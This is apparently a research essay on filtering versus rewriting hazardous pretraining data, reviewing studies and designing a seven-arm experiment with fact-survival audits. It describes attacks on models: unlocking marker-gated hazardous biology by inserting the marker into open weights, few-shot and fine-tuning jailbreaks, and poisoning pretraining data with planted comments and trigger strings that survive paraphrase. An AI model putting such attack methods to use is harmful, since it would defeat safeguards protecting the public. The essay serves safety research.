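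Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful documents from harmless ones using only a model's internal activity. The classifier did better on models that started earlier, especially those with markers. These models seem to separate harmful from harmless text more cleanly, which could help them refuse. The test doesn't measure whether they remember what the harmful text contained.

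### The case for training on bad data

A model that has seen harmful text may be easier to control afterwards. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for toxic language, using models of about a billion parameters trained on varying proportions of clean and toxic text. As the share of toxic text rose, the models wrote more toxic language by default, but the toxicity also became easier to remove.

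The proposed explanation is based on the fact that a concept such as toxicity often corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activity. If that direction overlaps with those for other concepts, such as anger or slang, suppressing it damages them too. Li, Chen and colleagues found that the toxicity direction overlapped less with others in models trained on more toxic text. They then tested detoxifying techniques such as inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's internal activity as it generates text. On two standard toxicity tests, the models trained on toxic text gave a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving ability.

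This is a good reason to doubt that training on less harmful text always makes a model safer. It applies best when the developer controls the model and can keep the correction on. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the correction out, and will then have the more toxic of the two models. Li, Chen and colleagues also studied a style of writing rather than knowledge, and a cleaner internal direction for dangerous chemistry wouldn't reduce what the model knows about it.

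### Keeping hazardous knowledge behind a marker

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, apply similar reasoning to hazardous biology. They deliberately keep the knowledge in the model and try to control when it comes out. Their method, Token Inoculation, starts from a finished chat model and has two stages:

1. They train the model further on 5,000 papers from the WMDP biology collection, mixed with encyclopedia text. An automatic score picks out sentences whose wording is closer to laboratory manipulation than to clinical medicine. These are about 40% of the sentences in the papers, and a special marker goes in front of each.
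2. They fine-tune the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the same material, with the marker placed just before the hazardous answer. They also include 500 of these questions without the marker, followed by a refusal.

The company that runs the model then leaves the marker out whenever it serves the public. The main model, which has 14 billion parameters, gave these results on WMDP-Bio:

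| Model | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| After Token Inoculation, marker supplied | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| After Token Inoculation, no marker | 10.1% | 86.3% |

The last two rows describe the same model with the same parameters. Guessing would score about 25%, so the 10.1% score without the marker indicates refusal rather than ignorance. When the model did answer without the marker, it was right about three-quarters of the time (10.1 out of 13.7). The model retains about as much hazardous biology knowledge as it had before the treatment, although the 10.1% alone could suggest that the knowledge was lost.

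Users can't unlock the answers by typing the marker into a question. Doing so made the model refuse slightly more often. But Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and they don't consider attackers who have them. Such an attacker could insert the marker in the right place, so Token Inoculation alone would be a poor defence for an open-weight model.

Lee and colleagues also argue that knowing a subject makes refusals more precise. Ordinary refusal training led their model to refuse 97 of 166 virology exam questions that it should have answered, and Token Inoculation cut this to 33. They also varied the proportion of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a rank correlation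 of 0.54.

That is moderate evidence, but a model that has learned wrong answers differs from one that was never trained on the subject. Rathi and Radford's model, which had medical tokens removed from its training data, also learned to refuse precisely, so precise refusal doesn't seem to require detailed knowledge.

### Turning hazardous papers into misinformation

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on hazardous papers that had been deliberately rewritten to be false. They hoped that a model that had learned false information about dangerous biology would resist learning the correct information better than a model that had learned nothing about it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. The subtler version swapped numbers, names and technical terms for wrong ones that a non-expert would find plausible. The cruder version kept the subject of each paragraph but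 replaced the information with muddled school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten papers into the training data for the annealing stage.

The false papers did little good. They seemed to make the models learn the real biology slightly more slowly during adversarial fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, they were more likely to raise the proxy scores than to lower them.

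The corvaline note illustrates how false biology could improve a biology score. Suppose the false version states that the resin needs powdered eggshell, and a test question about what corvaline needs in order to set offers oyster shell, candle wax, sea water and brass filings. A model trained on the false version will probably choose oyster shell, the correct answer, because it has learned that the additive is some kind of crushed shell.

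O'Brien and colleagues similarly think the false papers familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the tests. They also suspect that the rewrites failed to create coherent false beliefs because Claude altered each paper separately, so one might say eggshell and another chalk dust. Some true statements may also have survived, since the instructions for the subtler version were to leave common-knowledge biology unchanged.

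A faithful rewrite keeps the vocabulary of the original, so a model trained on it could outscore a model trained without the documents even if it had learned none of the dangerous specifics. False rewrites could serve as a control because they keep the vocabulary but change the facts. If faithful rewrites raised the score by eight points and false rewrites of the same papers raised it by six, most of the gain would probably come from familiarity with the subject rather than particular facts.

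### Facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues found that their models had less knowledge of hazardous biology when they deleted biology papers. This seems to contradict Maini and colleagues' finding that their model complied with more harmful requests after they deleted generally harmful text.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that deletion works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. A model can learn a fact like the setting temperature of corvaline only from the few documents that state it or from others that imply it, so deleting those documents keeps the model from learning the fact. But a model can pick up a tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, from many kinds of ordinary text, and seeing some bad behaviour may even help it learn what to avoid.

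O'Brien and colleagues tested two instruction-trained models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They attacked the models in several ways and then gave them 250 harmful requests. A judge model graded whether each response attempted to comply and whether it would work. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks on average, and it was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of other harmful requests with compliant answers.

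These results fit the hypothesis. O'Brien and colleagues cite another team that reached similar conclusions about removing capabilities, using models of up to 500 million parameters. The toxicity results of Li, Chen and colleagues also fit the hypothesis. But the tests on the *Safety Pretraining* models compared filtered with unfiltered data, so they add no evidence about rewriting. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the models are small and that larger ones might behave differently.

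My guess would be that the hypothesis is roughly right, though the evidence for it has a serious weakness.

One of the two main experiments deleted scientific text and tested knowledge, and the other deleted generally harmful text and tested compliance. Deletion may lower knowledge and raise compliance whatever the subject. If so, the model trained only on text with a score of 0 would also have lost facts about fraud and drugs, and O'Brien and colleagues' models, which had no formal instruction training, might have been more compliant if anyone had given them that training and tested them.

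Rathi and Radford's results give mixed evidence on this alternative. Refusal training worked well after they removed medical tokens but badly after they deleted whole documents, so the method of removal may matter as much as the kind of content.

The breadth of the filters could also explain part of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues deleted documents on a fairly narrow subject, while training only on score 0 excludes anything even mildly sensitive, including a lot of ordinary discussion of crime, war and prejudice. A model might handle harmful requests badly because it has missed that discussion rather than the harmful material. The models also differed in size, training data and later training.

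Fine-tuning attacks are probably easier against tendencies than against knowledge because compliance is a single habit, which an attacker can teach with a few thousand examples that carry over to new requests. Hazardous knowledge consists of many separate facts, and a model that learns one often still lacks the others. Deletion would therefore look more durable for facts than for tendencies even if seeing bad behaviour never helped a model to resist it.

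A cleaner test would delete each kind of text separately from the same corpus and measure both knowledge and compliance each time. Adding faithful rewrites would show whether they help with tendencies while leaving the facts in place. None of the studies described so far measures hazardous knowledge after both deleting and faithfully rewriting the same documents. If the hypothesis is right, a rewrite that keeps the precise facts should leave the model's knowledge about the same, so its share of the filtering effect should be near zero. A rewrite that drops those facts should come much closer to deletion.

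## Training runs that differ only in the treatment

To compare deleting and rewriting fairly, a team first fixes one list of flagged documents. It then makes several copies of the corpus that differ only in how those documents are treated, and trains a model on each copy. Any difference in what the models know should come from the treatment.

The closest existing experiment used fine-tuning and measured behaviour. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter chat model on ordinary conversations mixed with bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. One version of the data kept all the bad answers, one dropped a random quarter of them, and one replaced that quarter with correct answers to the same questions. A judge model then rated each trained model's answers to unrelated questions. It classed 28.5% as misaligned after training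 on the unchanged data, 26.8% after deletion and 19.5% after correction.

The design is worth copying, but we can't infer from the result how rewriting affects hazardous knowledge. Epifano replaced false statements with true ones, while a faithful rewrite of a hazardous document keeps statements that were already true.

The list has to stay fixed because the choice of documents also affects the result. When Epifano had a judge pick the most harmful quarter of the bad answers, correcting those lowered the rate by 3.5 points more than correcting the random quarter. In a pretraining experiment, the list could easily change by accident. The rewriting model might refuse to rewrite the most alarming documents, and if the team left those out, the rewriting arm would partly test deletion. It's safer to take such documents off the list and delete them from every arm, including the untouched one.

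### Seven arms

Suppose the corvaline note is on the list, and the team also has a harmless article about the history of varnish.

| Arm | What the team does with the flagged documents | What the model reads in place of the note |
|---|---|---|
| A. Untouched | Leave them alone | The chemist's note |
| B. Deleted | Delete them and add benign text on nearby topics | The varnish article |
| C. Faithful rewrite | Rewrite them, keeping the facts and adding context about risks | A lesson with a warning, the temperature, the additive and the time limit |
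| D. Selective rewrite | Rewrite them with the same context but omit technical specifics | A lesson with a warning and none of those three facts |
| E. Context only | Keep the original text and add the same context around it | The chemist's note with the teacher's warning before and after it |
| F. Neutral paraphrase | Rewrite them, keeping the facts and adding no context | A lesson with the three facts and no warning |
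| G. Synthetic refill | Delete them and add rewrites of benign documents | A lesson about varnish |

Each of the controls answers a question that the main comparison leaves open:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| C against B | The main question: how much more a model knows after reading faithful rewrites than after deletion |
| C against F | The framing, meaning the warnings and other context |
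| F against A | The paraphrasing |
| D against C | The omitted technical detail |
| G against B | The style of synthetic text |
| E against A | The context without any paraphrasing |

The main comparison can be split into parts. Writing *K* for each arm's score on the knowledge test,

$$K_C - K_B = \underbrace{(K_C - K_F)}_{\text{framing}} + \underbrace{(K_F - K_G)}_{\text{flagged content}} + \underbrace{(K_G - K_B)}_{\text{synthetic style}}$$

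Suppose the deleted arm (B) scores 30%, the synthetic refill 33%, the neutral paraphrase 47% and the faithful rewrite (C) 45%. The 15-point gap between C and B is the sum of 3 points from style (33 − 30), 14 from the flagged content (47 − 33) and −2 from framing (45 − 47). The 3 points from style would have appeared even if the flagged documents had contained nothing dangerous.

The split works only if the same model writes C, F and G in the same formats. If C consisted of classroom lessons and F of encyclopedia entries, the difference between them would combine the effects of the warnings and the format. The team should also rewrite for G the same documents it uses to refill B, so that those two arms differ as little as possible except in style.

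There is evidence that the controls are worth having, because paraphrasing can change test scores even when it isn't meant to change the content. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defending models against poisoned training data, reports tests of four models fine-tuned on rewritten versions of an ordinary instruction dataset. One rewriting method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions by 8.1 points, but that method and plain paraphrasing each lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Paraphrasing can also change the meaning of a text. Epifano told a rewriting model to preserve every claim, and it still turned "often considered harmless" into "completely safe". The neutral paraphrases therefore need the same check for surviving facts as the rewrites with warnings.

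*Synthetic style* can affect a model too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of one partly trained model on different text just before chat training, to see which would keep refusing harmful requests after further training on other things. Text about safety helped most consistently. But synthetic educational text that wasn't focused on safety also helped on two of their three tests, and its final refusal rate did not differ significantly from that of the safety text. Synthetic style could likewise account for some of a rewriting arm's effect on behaviour, and its effect on knowledge scores is unknown.

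Arms D and E have less exact precedents. The closest to D is the token removal that Rathi and Radford tested, but their method blanked out every medical word it could find, while a selective rewrite would keep the subject and remove only the working details. The closest to E is the marker that Maini and colleagues inserted at random places in unsafe text, filling about 5% of the positions. It flags the original text as unsafe with no explanation, and they tested only its effect on compliance.

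### Which four to run first

A team that can run only four arms should probably choose A, B, C and D. The first three give the share of the filtering effect. D makes sense as the fourth if faithful rewriting leaves most of the knowledge in place, as the evidence so far suggests. In that case, E and F would mostly explain a very small difference, whereas D would show whether *any* kind of rewriting can match deletion, which a developer would want to know.

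F is the obvious alternative. If the faithful rewrite scored far below the untouched arm, the team would want to know whether the warnings or the paraphrasing caused the difference, and it couldn't tell from D. But it would be a mistake to run F before knowing that there is a difference to explain, since the team can add F later if it has saved the data order and the training settings.

Leaving out G is riskier, because synthetic style could bias the main comparison. Questions on unrelated subjects would help detect this bias. If C also outscores B on those, part of its lead on hazardous questions is probably unrelated to the flagged documents. A team could instead drop B and use G as its deletion arm, which would remove the problem. But hardly any developers who delete documents replace them with synthetic lessons, so the result would be less relevant to what developers do.

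### What to put in the gap

The text that replaces deleted documents can change the result. O'Brien calls the choice of replacement text a subtle but important setting, and reports that extra general biology made up for most of the harmless knowledge lost to filtering. The MMLU scores published by O'Brien and colleagues are consistent with this. The model that received approved science documents as replacement text lost almost nothing, while the model with the strong filter throughout lost slightly more. However, the two filters also deleted different amounts of text, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the replacement text alone.

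Epifano tested refill more directly by deleting the bad answers and adding correct answers to new medical questions. Averaged over six runs, this lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 3.8 points compared with plain deletion, and correcting the original answers instead lowered it by another 5.1 points. So a bit under half of correction's advantage over plain deletion came from having more good medical answers of any kind, and an experiment without refill would have included that part in the measured effect of correction.

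The text that replaces deleted documents in arm B should come from closely related subjects. If the team replaced virology papers with football reports, the model might do badly on hazardous questions because it had read too little biology to understand them. Deletion would then look more effective than it is, and the team would underestimate rewriting's share of the filtering effect.

Refill can also be too similar to the deleted documents. An article on other resins might mention that corvaline sets at about 60 °C, which would put back some of what the team removed. The team should run its classifier over the refill and search it for the facts on the test. It should also choose the refill before looking at any results, because choosing it afterwards would let the team make deletion look better or worse.

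### Matching by document and by token

For example, a corpus of 100 billion tokens with 5% flagged has 95 billion tokens of ordinary text and 5 billion of flagged text, or 5 million flagged documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. If the rewrites are half as long as their sources, rewriting each flagged document once yields 2.5 billion tokens, which leaves the faithful-rewrite arm 2.5 billion tokens short of the original 100 billion.

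Stopping that run early would leave it about 600 training steps short of the roughly 23,800 that the full corpus takes, assuming the batch size that O'Brien and colleagues used, about 4.2 million tokens per step. The difference is small but easy to avoid. Stopping early would also upset the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the model's updates over the course of training and should reach the same point in every arm.

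Experimenters could also ask for longer rewrites. Epifano told the rewriting model to stay within 25% of the original length, which seems sensible where the format allows it. But a rewriting model that has to stretch a short note into a long lesson may add facts from its own training, and the rewrite could then teach more than the original did.

That leaves two ways to fill the space. *Matching by document* uses one rewrite for each flagged document and fills the remaining 2.5 billion tokens with benign text. *Matching by token* fills all 5 billion tokens with rewrites, for instance by writing two versions of each document.

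| Arm | Ordinary text | Flagged text or rewrites | Refill | Times the model reads the note or a rewrite of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untouched | 95B | 5B | 0 | 1 |
| B. Deleted | 95B | 0 | 5B | 0 |
| C. Matched by document | 95B | 2.5B | 2.5B | 1 |
| C. Matched by token | 95B | 5B | 0 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 100 billion tokens, so the training budgets are equal whichever method the team uses, but the number of times the model sees each fact differs. With token matching, the fact that corvaline sets at 61 °C appears twice in the rewritten arm's training data, in different wordings, and once in the untouched arm's. If the rewritten arm then scored higher than the untouched one, the reason could be that models learn more from lessons than from rough notes, or only that repetition helps them learn.

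Document matching is the better choice for the main experiment. It keeps the number of exposures equal and resembles what most developers would do: rewrite each document once and use the leftover tokens for other text. The refill for C should be half of the same text used to refill B. The two arms then share 97.5 billion tokens and differ only in whether the remaining 2.5 billion are rewrites or benign text.

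The drawback of document matching is that the rewrites make up only 2.5% of the corpus, while the originals made up 5%. If the flagged text also teaches general familiarity with the subject, the rewritten arm gets less of that. One extra run with token matching would show whether this matters. It would also help developers who plan to produce several rewrites of each document to get more training data.

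Repeating ordinary text is a third way to fill the space, and researchers commonly do it when good text is scarce. In one example in *Recycling the Web* (2025), a paper on rewriting mediocre web pages for pretraining, strict quality filtering leaves 7.2 billion tokens for a budget of 28.8 billion, so the model would train on everything four times. Repeating 2.5% of a corpus once is far less repetition than that. But the repeated text would mostly be about unrelated subjects, so it has the same weakness as the football reports.

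### Keeping the order and the seeds the same

Models train on fixed-length sequences of text, so shortening a document moves everything after it earlier in training. The effect is negligible for one rewrite but not for 5 million. If the team put all of its refill at the end, then halfway through training the faithful-rewrite arm would be about 300 steps further through the corpus than the untouched arm, and the two would be training on different ordinary text at every step.

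Giving each flagged document a slot of fixed length avoids this, because everything outside the slots stays in the same position in every arm. For example, a 1,000-token slot holds the original document in the untouched arm, a 500-token rewrite followed by 500 tokens of refill in the faithful-rewrite arm, and the same 500 tokens of refill plus 500 more in the deleted arm.

Arm E adds context to a document that already fills its slot. If the context takes 100 tokens, the team has to lengthen every slot to 1,100 tokens in all seven arms. The slots then take up 5.5 billion tokens, so the team has to remove the same half a billion tokens of ordinary text from every arm.

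The position of documents in a training run can matter a good deal. Lu and colleagues had two copies of a model read the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. After identical further training, the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell by 35 points in the copy that had read the safety text last and by 51 points in the other. Glarou and Jaggi pushed models away from medical text at different points in pretraining. With the number of these steps held fixed, starting later made the medical knowledge harder to restore. If the refill or the rewrites all came at the end of a run, the experiment would partly test timing.

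Two training runs on the same corpus produce slightly different models because training involves chance. The random seed is a number that usually determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. The team should use the same few seeds in every arm and compare the arms seed by seed. Epifano did this with three seeds per arm. Repeating one comparison with three new seeds changed the gap between refilled deletion and correction from 3.7 points to 6.6. With one run per arm, a team could easily mistake a chance difference of that size for an effect of the treatment. Three seeds per arm is a reasonable minimum, and small effects will need more.

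### Branching from one checkpoint

Training every arm from scratch takes a lot of compute. Researchers can use less by training a single model partway, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that point), and starting all the arms from it. Every arm then has an identical training history up to the branch.

Lu and colleagues used this design. They split a 1-billion-parameter model, already trained on about 49 billion tokens, into six branches and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. All six branches then had identical training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which their refusal rates were almost the same. A further round of training, on pairs of answers scored by an AI system, didn't target safety, but it lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety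 branch.

Some of their controls would be useful in an experiment on knowledge. They had only 219 million tokens of safety text, so that branch trained on the text 2.3 times on average. To check whether repetition explained the result, they trained another version on a single pass through the text, and most of the effect remained. Repetition might matter much more for learning facts than for maintaining refusals, so a team that repeats its rewrites should run the same check.

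The checkpoint with no extra training text lost 37.8 points of refusal, more than the web branch did, so even ordinary web text had helped a little. Safety text would have seemed to reduce the loss by about 14 points compared with that checkpoint, but it reduced the loss by 8 compared with the web branch. The 8-point figure is fairer because both branches received extra text, which is another reason to replace the deleted documents with other text instead of leaving that arm short.

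The design has two weaknesses that a knowledge experiment shouldn't copy. Lu and colleagues used three seeds for the later training and the evaluation, but apparently did not vary the seed when training on the 500 million tokens that made the branches different. An experiment on facts learned from those tokens most needs to repeat that stage. Their models also scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so they would have no knowledge of hazardous biology for deletion to remove.

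A later checkpoint would contain more knowledge, but the same amount of new text would change it less. Lu and colleagues repeated the test from checkpoints at 504 billion and 4 trillion tokens, and the advantage of the safety text fell from 9.1 points to 3.0 and then to 0.5. By then the 500 million tokens made up about one part in 8,000 of what the model had read. Reducing the extra text at the early checkpoint had a similar effect, so the advantage seems to depend on the amount of new text relative to what the model has already read. A branch from a late checkpoint therefore needs a lot of new text.

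O'Brien and colleagues released checkpoints from just before annealing, for both the unfiltered model and several filtered ones. The arms of an experiment could branch from one of these checkpoints. Annealing used a tenth as many tokens as the stage before it, so each arm would take about one-eleventh as much compute as training it from scratch.

Which checkpoint to use depends on the question. The unfiltered model was already trained on the hazardous web pages. If it learned from one of them that corvaline sets at 61 °C, deleting the note from the annealing text won't remove that knowledge, and all seven arms may give the right answer. The gap between the untouched and deleted arms would then shrink, making a share of it harder to measure. Invented facts that appear only in the annealing documents would avoid this problem, because no branch could have learned them earlier.

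The filtered checkpoint is a better starting point for testing real knowledge. It was trained on few of the hazardous documents, so the arms would show how much hazardous knowledge the originals, the rewrites and the refill each add to a model that starts with little. All four filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested used filtered data in both pretraining and annealing, so their results don't show how much hazardous knowledge comes from annealing alone. An untouched arm that branched from the filtered checkpoint would measure that.

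Branching from either checkpoint cannot show what happens when a model trains on rewrites from the start. A model can forget facts it learned early, or have them reinforced by other documents, over hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas it is tested soon after it learns facts during annealing. A model that already knows some biology may also learn more from a brief mention in a rewrite than a new model would. Results from a late branch could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of treating the whole corpus.

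A sensible compromise would be to run all the arms from the filtered checkpoint, then train smaller models from scratch for arms A, B and C. The smaller models must still be capable enough to learn something about the subject, which limits the savings. If rewriting achieves a similar share of the filtering effect in both experiments, the runs from the checkpoint are probably a fair guide. If the shares differ, a developer who plans to treat the whole corpus should trust the runs from scratch.

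## What a rewrite keeps, drops and adds

Arms C and D test different treatments only if the rewriting model kept the technical facts in one arm's rewrites and left them out of the other's. A team has to measure this before training on the rewrites. Otherwise it could spend its whole budget comparing deletion with rewrites whose technical content it doesn't know.

### Many treatments under one name

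Maini and colleagues produced their rewrites with Llama 3.1 8B and picked a prompt at random for each document. They mention twelve prompts and print seven. The formats in those seven are a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED-style talk, a children's video, a conversation between a parent and child, and one between two friends, all for a middle-school audience.

The seven prompts specify different content. The textbook version should include every core idea, plus definitions or examples, the talk should include metaphors or anecdotes, and the video should include simple analogies. None of the prompts mentions numbers, so a model could drop every quantity in a document and still follow its instructions.

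The example that Maini and colleagues chose to show the method working suggests that this happens. The source is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It includes the place, the year, the number of victims and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people "hanging from trees", and the parent explains what lynching was and how racism led to it. The printed part of the rewrite keeps the subject but omits all four of those details, and it adds the trees, which are not in the source. This is only one example, and some of the missing facts may come later in the conversation, but it should make us less confident that these prompts preserve facts.

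O'Brien and colleagues had nearly the opposite aim when they rewrote hazardous papers as lectures, exams and articles. These had to stay hazardous so that the classifier could learn from them. The exams were supposed to test technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper, and the lectures to add examples. The classifier's training set contained about 45,800 of these rewrites, made from 15,231 papers, each labeled hazardous like its source.

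One team treated lessons made from harmful documents as safe training text, while another treated lessons made from hazardous papers as hazardous. Both could be right, because the teams gave the rewriting model different instructions.

An easy first check is to run the rewrites through the classifier that flagged the originals. If it still flags most of them, they probably haven't changed much in substance. But it might also flag a selective rewrite that keeps the vocabulary and omits the working details, so this check can't replace counting the facts in the rewrites.

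Maini and colleagues checked their rewrites by counting phrases such as "mass shooting" and "credit card fraud" before and after, and the phrases became much rarer. This count is useful for judging the text's tone, but the corvaline note contains no such phrase in either version, so the rewrite could keep the 61 °C without affecting the count.

### Checking a rewrite claim by claim

An audit of the facts needs a list of what the source claims and a way to look for each claim in the rewrite. It could go like this:

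1. Split the source into single claims, each of which makes sense alone. "It needs 4 g per litre" becomes "Corvaline needs 4 g of powdered oyster shell per litre". Fix this list before anyone sees a rewrite.
2. Sort the claims by kind: names, quantities, the order of steps, and explanations.
3. For each claim, ask a judge model whether the rewrite still implies it. The exact words don't matter. "One degree above 60" still gives away the temperature, while "a warm room" doesn't.
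4. Split the rewrite into claims in the same way, and mark any that the source doesn't imply.
5. Have people repeat a sample of these judgements without seeing the model's answers.

The judge should see the claim and the rewrite but not the source, or it may credit the rewrite with something that appears only in the source. It may also accept a true claim based on prior knowledge, even if the rewrite doesn't contain it. Adding decoy claims, such as a wrong temperature or a true fact that appears in neither text, would show how often the judge wrongly accepts a claim.

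The human sample can then correct the totals. Suppose the judge marks 70% of claims as surviving. People check 200 of those and agree with 190. They also check 200 claims that the judge marked as lost, and find that 60 are in the rewrite after all, perhaps spread over several lines of dialogue. The corrected survival rate is

$$0.70 \times \frac{190}{200} + 0.30 \times \frac{60}{200} = 0.755$$

or about 76%. The sample should cover every format and every kind of claim, because a judge that reads textbook chapters well may do badly on conversations.

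For hazardous documents, the checkers need enough expertise to recognise a disguised technical detail, and the team must restrict who sees the claim lists. The team could publish a parallel audit of harmless science papers rewritten with the same prompts. The rewriting model might be less cautious with those papers, so the published figures would be only a rough guide to the figures for hazardous documents.

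### Twenty claims about marmalade

Here is a harmless source:

> For marmalade, take 1 kg of Seville oranges, which have more pectin than sweet ones, 2 litres of water, 2 kg of granulated sugar and the juice of one lemon. Cut the peel into 3 mm strips and tie the pips in muslin, as they are rich in pectin. Soak the peel and pips overnight, then simmer them for two hours. Remove the pips before adding the sugar, because sugar stops the peel softening. Boil hard until the marmalade sets, then let it stand for 15 minutes so that the peel doesn't float, and fill the jars.

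And here is a rewrite in the style of a classroom lesson:

> Class, today's subject needs care. Boiling sugar causes serious burns, so only adults should make marmalade. They use 1 kg of Seville oranges, 2 kg of sugar and some lemon juice. Seville oranges taste bitter but have more pectin than sweet ones. Pectin makes marmalade set, and the pips are rich in it, so cooks tie them in muslin and soak them overnight with the peel before simmering everything. They take the pips out and then add the sugar, which stops the peel softening. Next they boil the mixture to 105 °C, when it is ready to set. They let it stand for a while before filling the jars, so that the peel doesn't float.

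The source can be split into twenty claims:

| Kind of claim | In the source | Still in the rewrite | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (Seville oranges, granulated sugar, lemon juice, muslin) | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Quantities (three weights and volumes, one lemon, 3 mm, overnight, two hours, 15 minutes) | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Order (soak then simmer, pips out before sugar, boil after sugar, stand before filling) | 4 | 4 | 100% |
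| Explanations (two about pectin, one about softening, one about floating) | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| All | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The 70% average obscures a large difference, because the lesson keeps the whole method but loses most of the measurements. If the danger lay in the quantities, this rewrite would be fairly close to a selective one, but if it lay in the order of the steps, the rewrite would be completely faithful. A team could require, for example, at least 90% survival for every kind of technical claim in arm C and at most 10% in arm D. Those thresholds are arbitrary, but this rewrite would fail any reasonable pair for both arms.

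The lesson also makes five claims that the recipe doesn't: that boiling sugar causes serious burns, that only adults should make marmalade, that Seville oranges are bitter, that pectin makes marmalade set, and that the mixture is ready at 105 °C. With the 14 surviving claims, that makes 19, so

$$\text{addition rate} = \frac{\text{claims in the rewrite that the source does not imply}}{\text{all claims in the rewrite}} = \frac{5}{19} \approx 26\%$$

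The prompt called for the two warnings, and the remarks about bitterness and pectin are harmless background. But the recipe gave no temperature, only an instruction to boil the mixture until it sets, and the rewriting model supplied one from its own training. A beginner might well find the temperature more useful than the five quantities that the lesson dropped.

Added details could be a serious problem with real hazardous documents, many of which are vague or incomplete. A rewriting model that knows the subject and is prompted to explain clearly could fill in the gaps. The auditors should report technical additions separately and check whether they are true. A small model that knows little about the subject may add fewer correct details, but it may also invent more wrong ones.

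### What an ordinary paraphrase loses

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone could influence future models by posting comments across the web. Developers sometimes have a model rewrite web text to improve its quality, so the team also tested which kinds of planted text would survive rewriting. They inserted comments into copies of real web pages and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages one paragraph at a time, in the style of an encyclopedia.

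| Planted text | Pages on which it survived |
|---|---|
| Content of an unsafe answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| Short meaningless trigger string | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Earlier text repeated word for word | 1.0% |

The paraphrases preserved meaning far better than form, but they dropped about a third of the claims even though the prompt asked only for a paraphrase. If the neutral paraphrases in arm F lost as large a share of their hazardous claims, the model's score could fall because of the missing claims, and the team might wrongly attribute the fall to the change of style.

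A document's own facts would probably survive rewriting more often than the planted comments did. Most of those comments were unrelated to the pages around them, so a paraphrasing model may have dropped them as clutter. It's also unclear what the trigger strings imply for technical names. A strain name or a part number looks like a meaningless string too, but it usually has a role in its sentence, which should make the model more likely to keep it. Counting names separately in the audit would show whether it does.

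### The same fact in several wordings

A survival rate for single rewrites can understate what a model gets to read. If each rewrite keeps a given claim with probability $s$, and the team makes $r$ rewrites of the document, then the chance that at least one of them keeps the claim is

$$1 - (1 - s)^r$$

The marmalade lesson kept 38% of the quantities. At that rate, three rewrites would preserve a given quantity at least once about 76% of the time, and five rewrites about 90% of the time. These figures assume that each rewrite drops details independently. A model probably drops the same dull measurements every time, so the real figures would be lower. The same arithmetic applies when several flagged documents state one fact, and dangerous facts may well appear in more than one paper. The audit should therefore follow a sample of facts across the whole corpus and count how often each one would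 appear in training.

Training a model on a fact in different words also seems to make the fact easier to retrieve. The classic evidence is from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

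| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One version | 9.7% |
| Five versions in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five versions in different words and orders | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorised its text almost perfectly and could continue a biography, but it couldn't answer questions about it. More repetition didn't solve the problem, since even a larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times answered them badly.

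To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tested where in a biography each fact became readable from the model's internal activity. When the model had trained on one fixed version of each biography, the employer became readable only just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned something like "the person with this birthday, this city and this university works here", which doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name. When it had trained on varied versions, the employer was readable as soon as the name appeared.

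"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1, Knowledge Storage and Extraction" recommends rewriting pretraining data so that models can use what they memorise, particularly when the data is rare but important, and describes a small model as good enough to do the rewriting. Hazardous details are also rare, so a developer who makes several faithful rewrites of each flagged document is following the paper's advice for teaching a model those details.

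Three of their other results suggest that even a single rewrite could help a model learn:

- Replacing pronouns with the person's full name made facts easier to retrieve. Most of the prompts that Maini and colleagues print require every sentence to be safe when read alone, and a model might meet that requirement by naming the subject each time.
- Mixing in questions and answers about half the people during pretraining raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with one biography each. Conversations between a parent and a curious child are full of questions and answers.
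- Varying the biographies of some people improved answers about people with only one version. Rewrites of the flagged documents might similarly make it easier to retrieve facts from hazardous documents that the filter missed.

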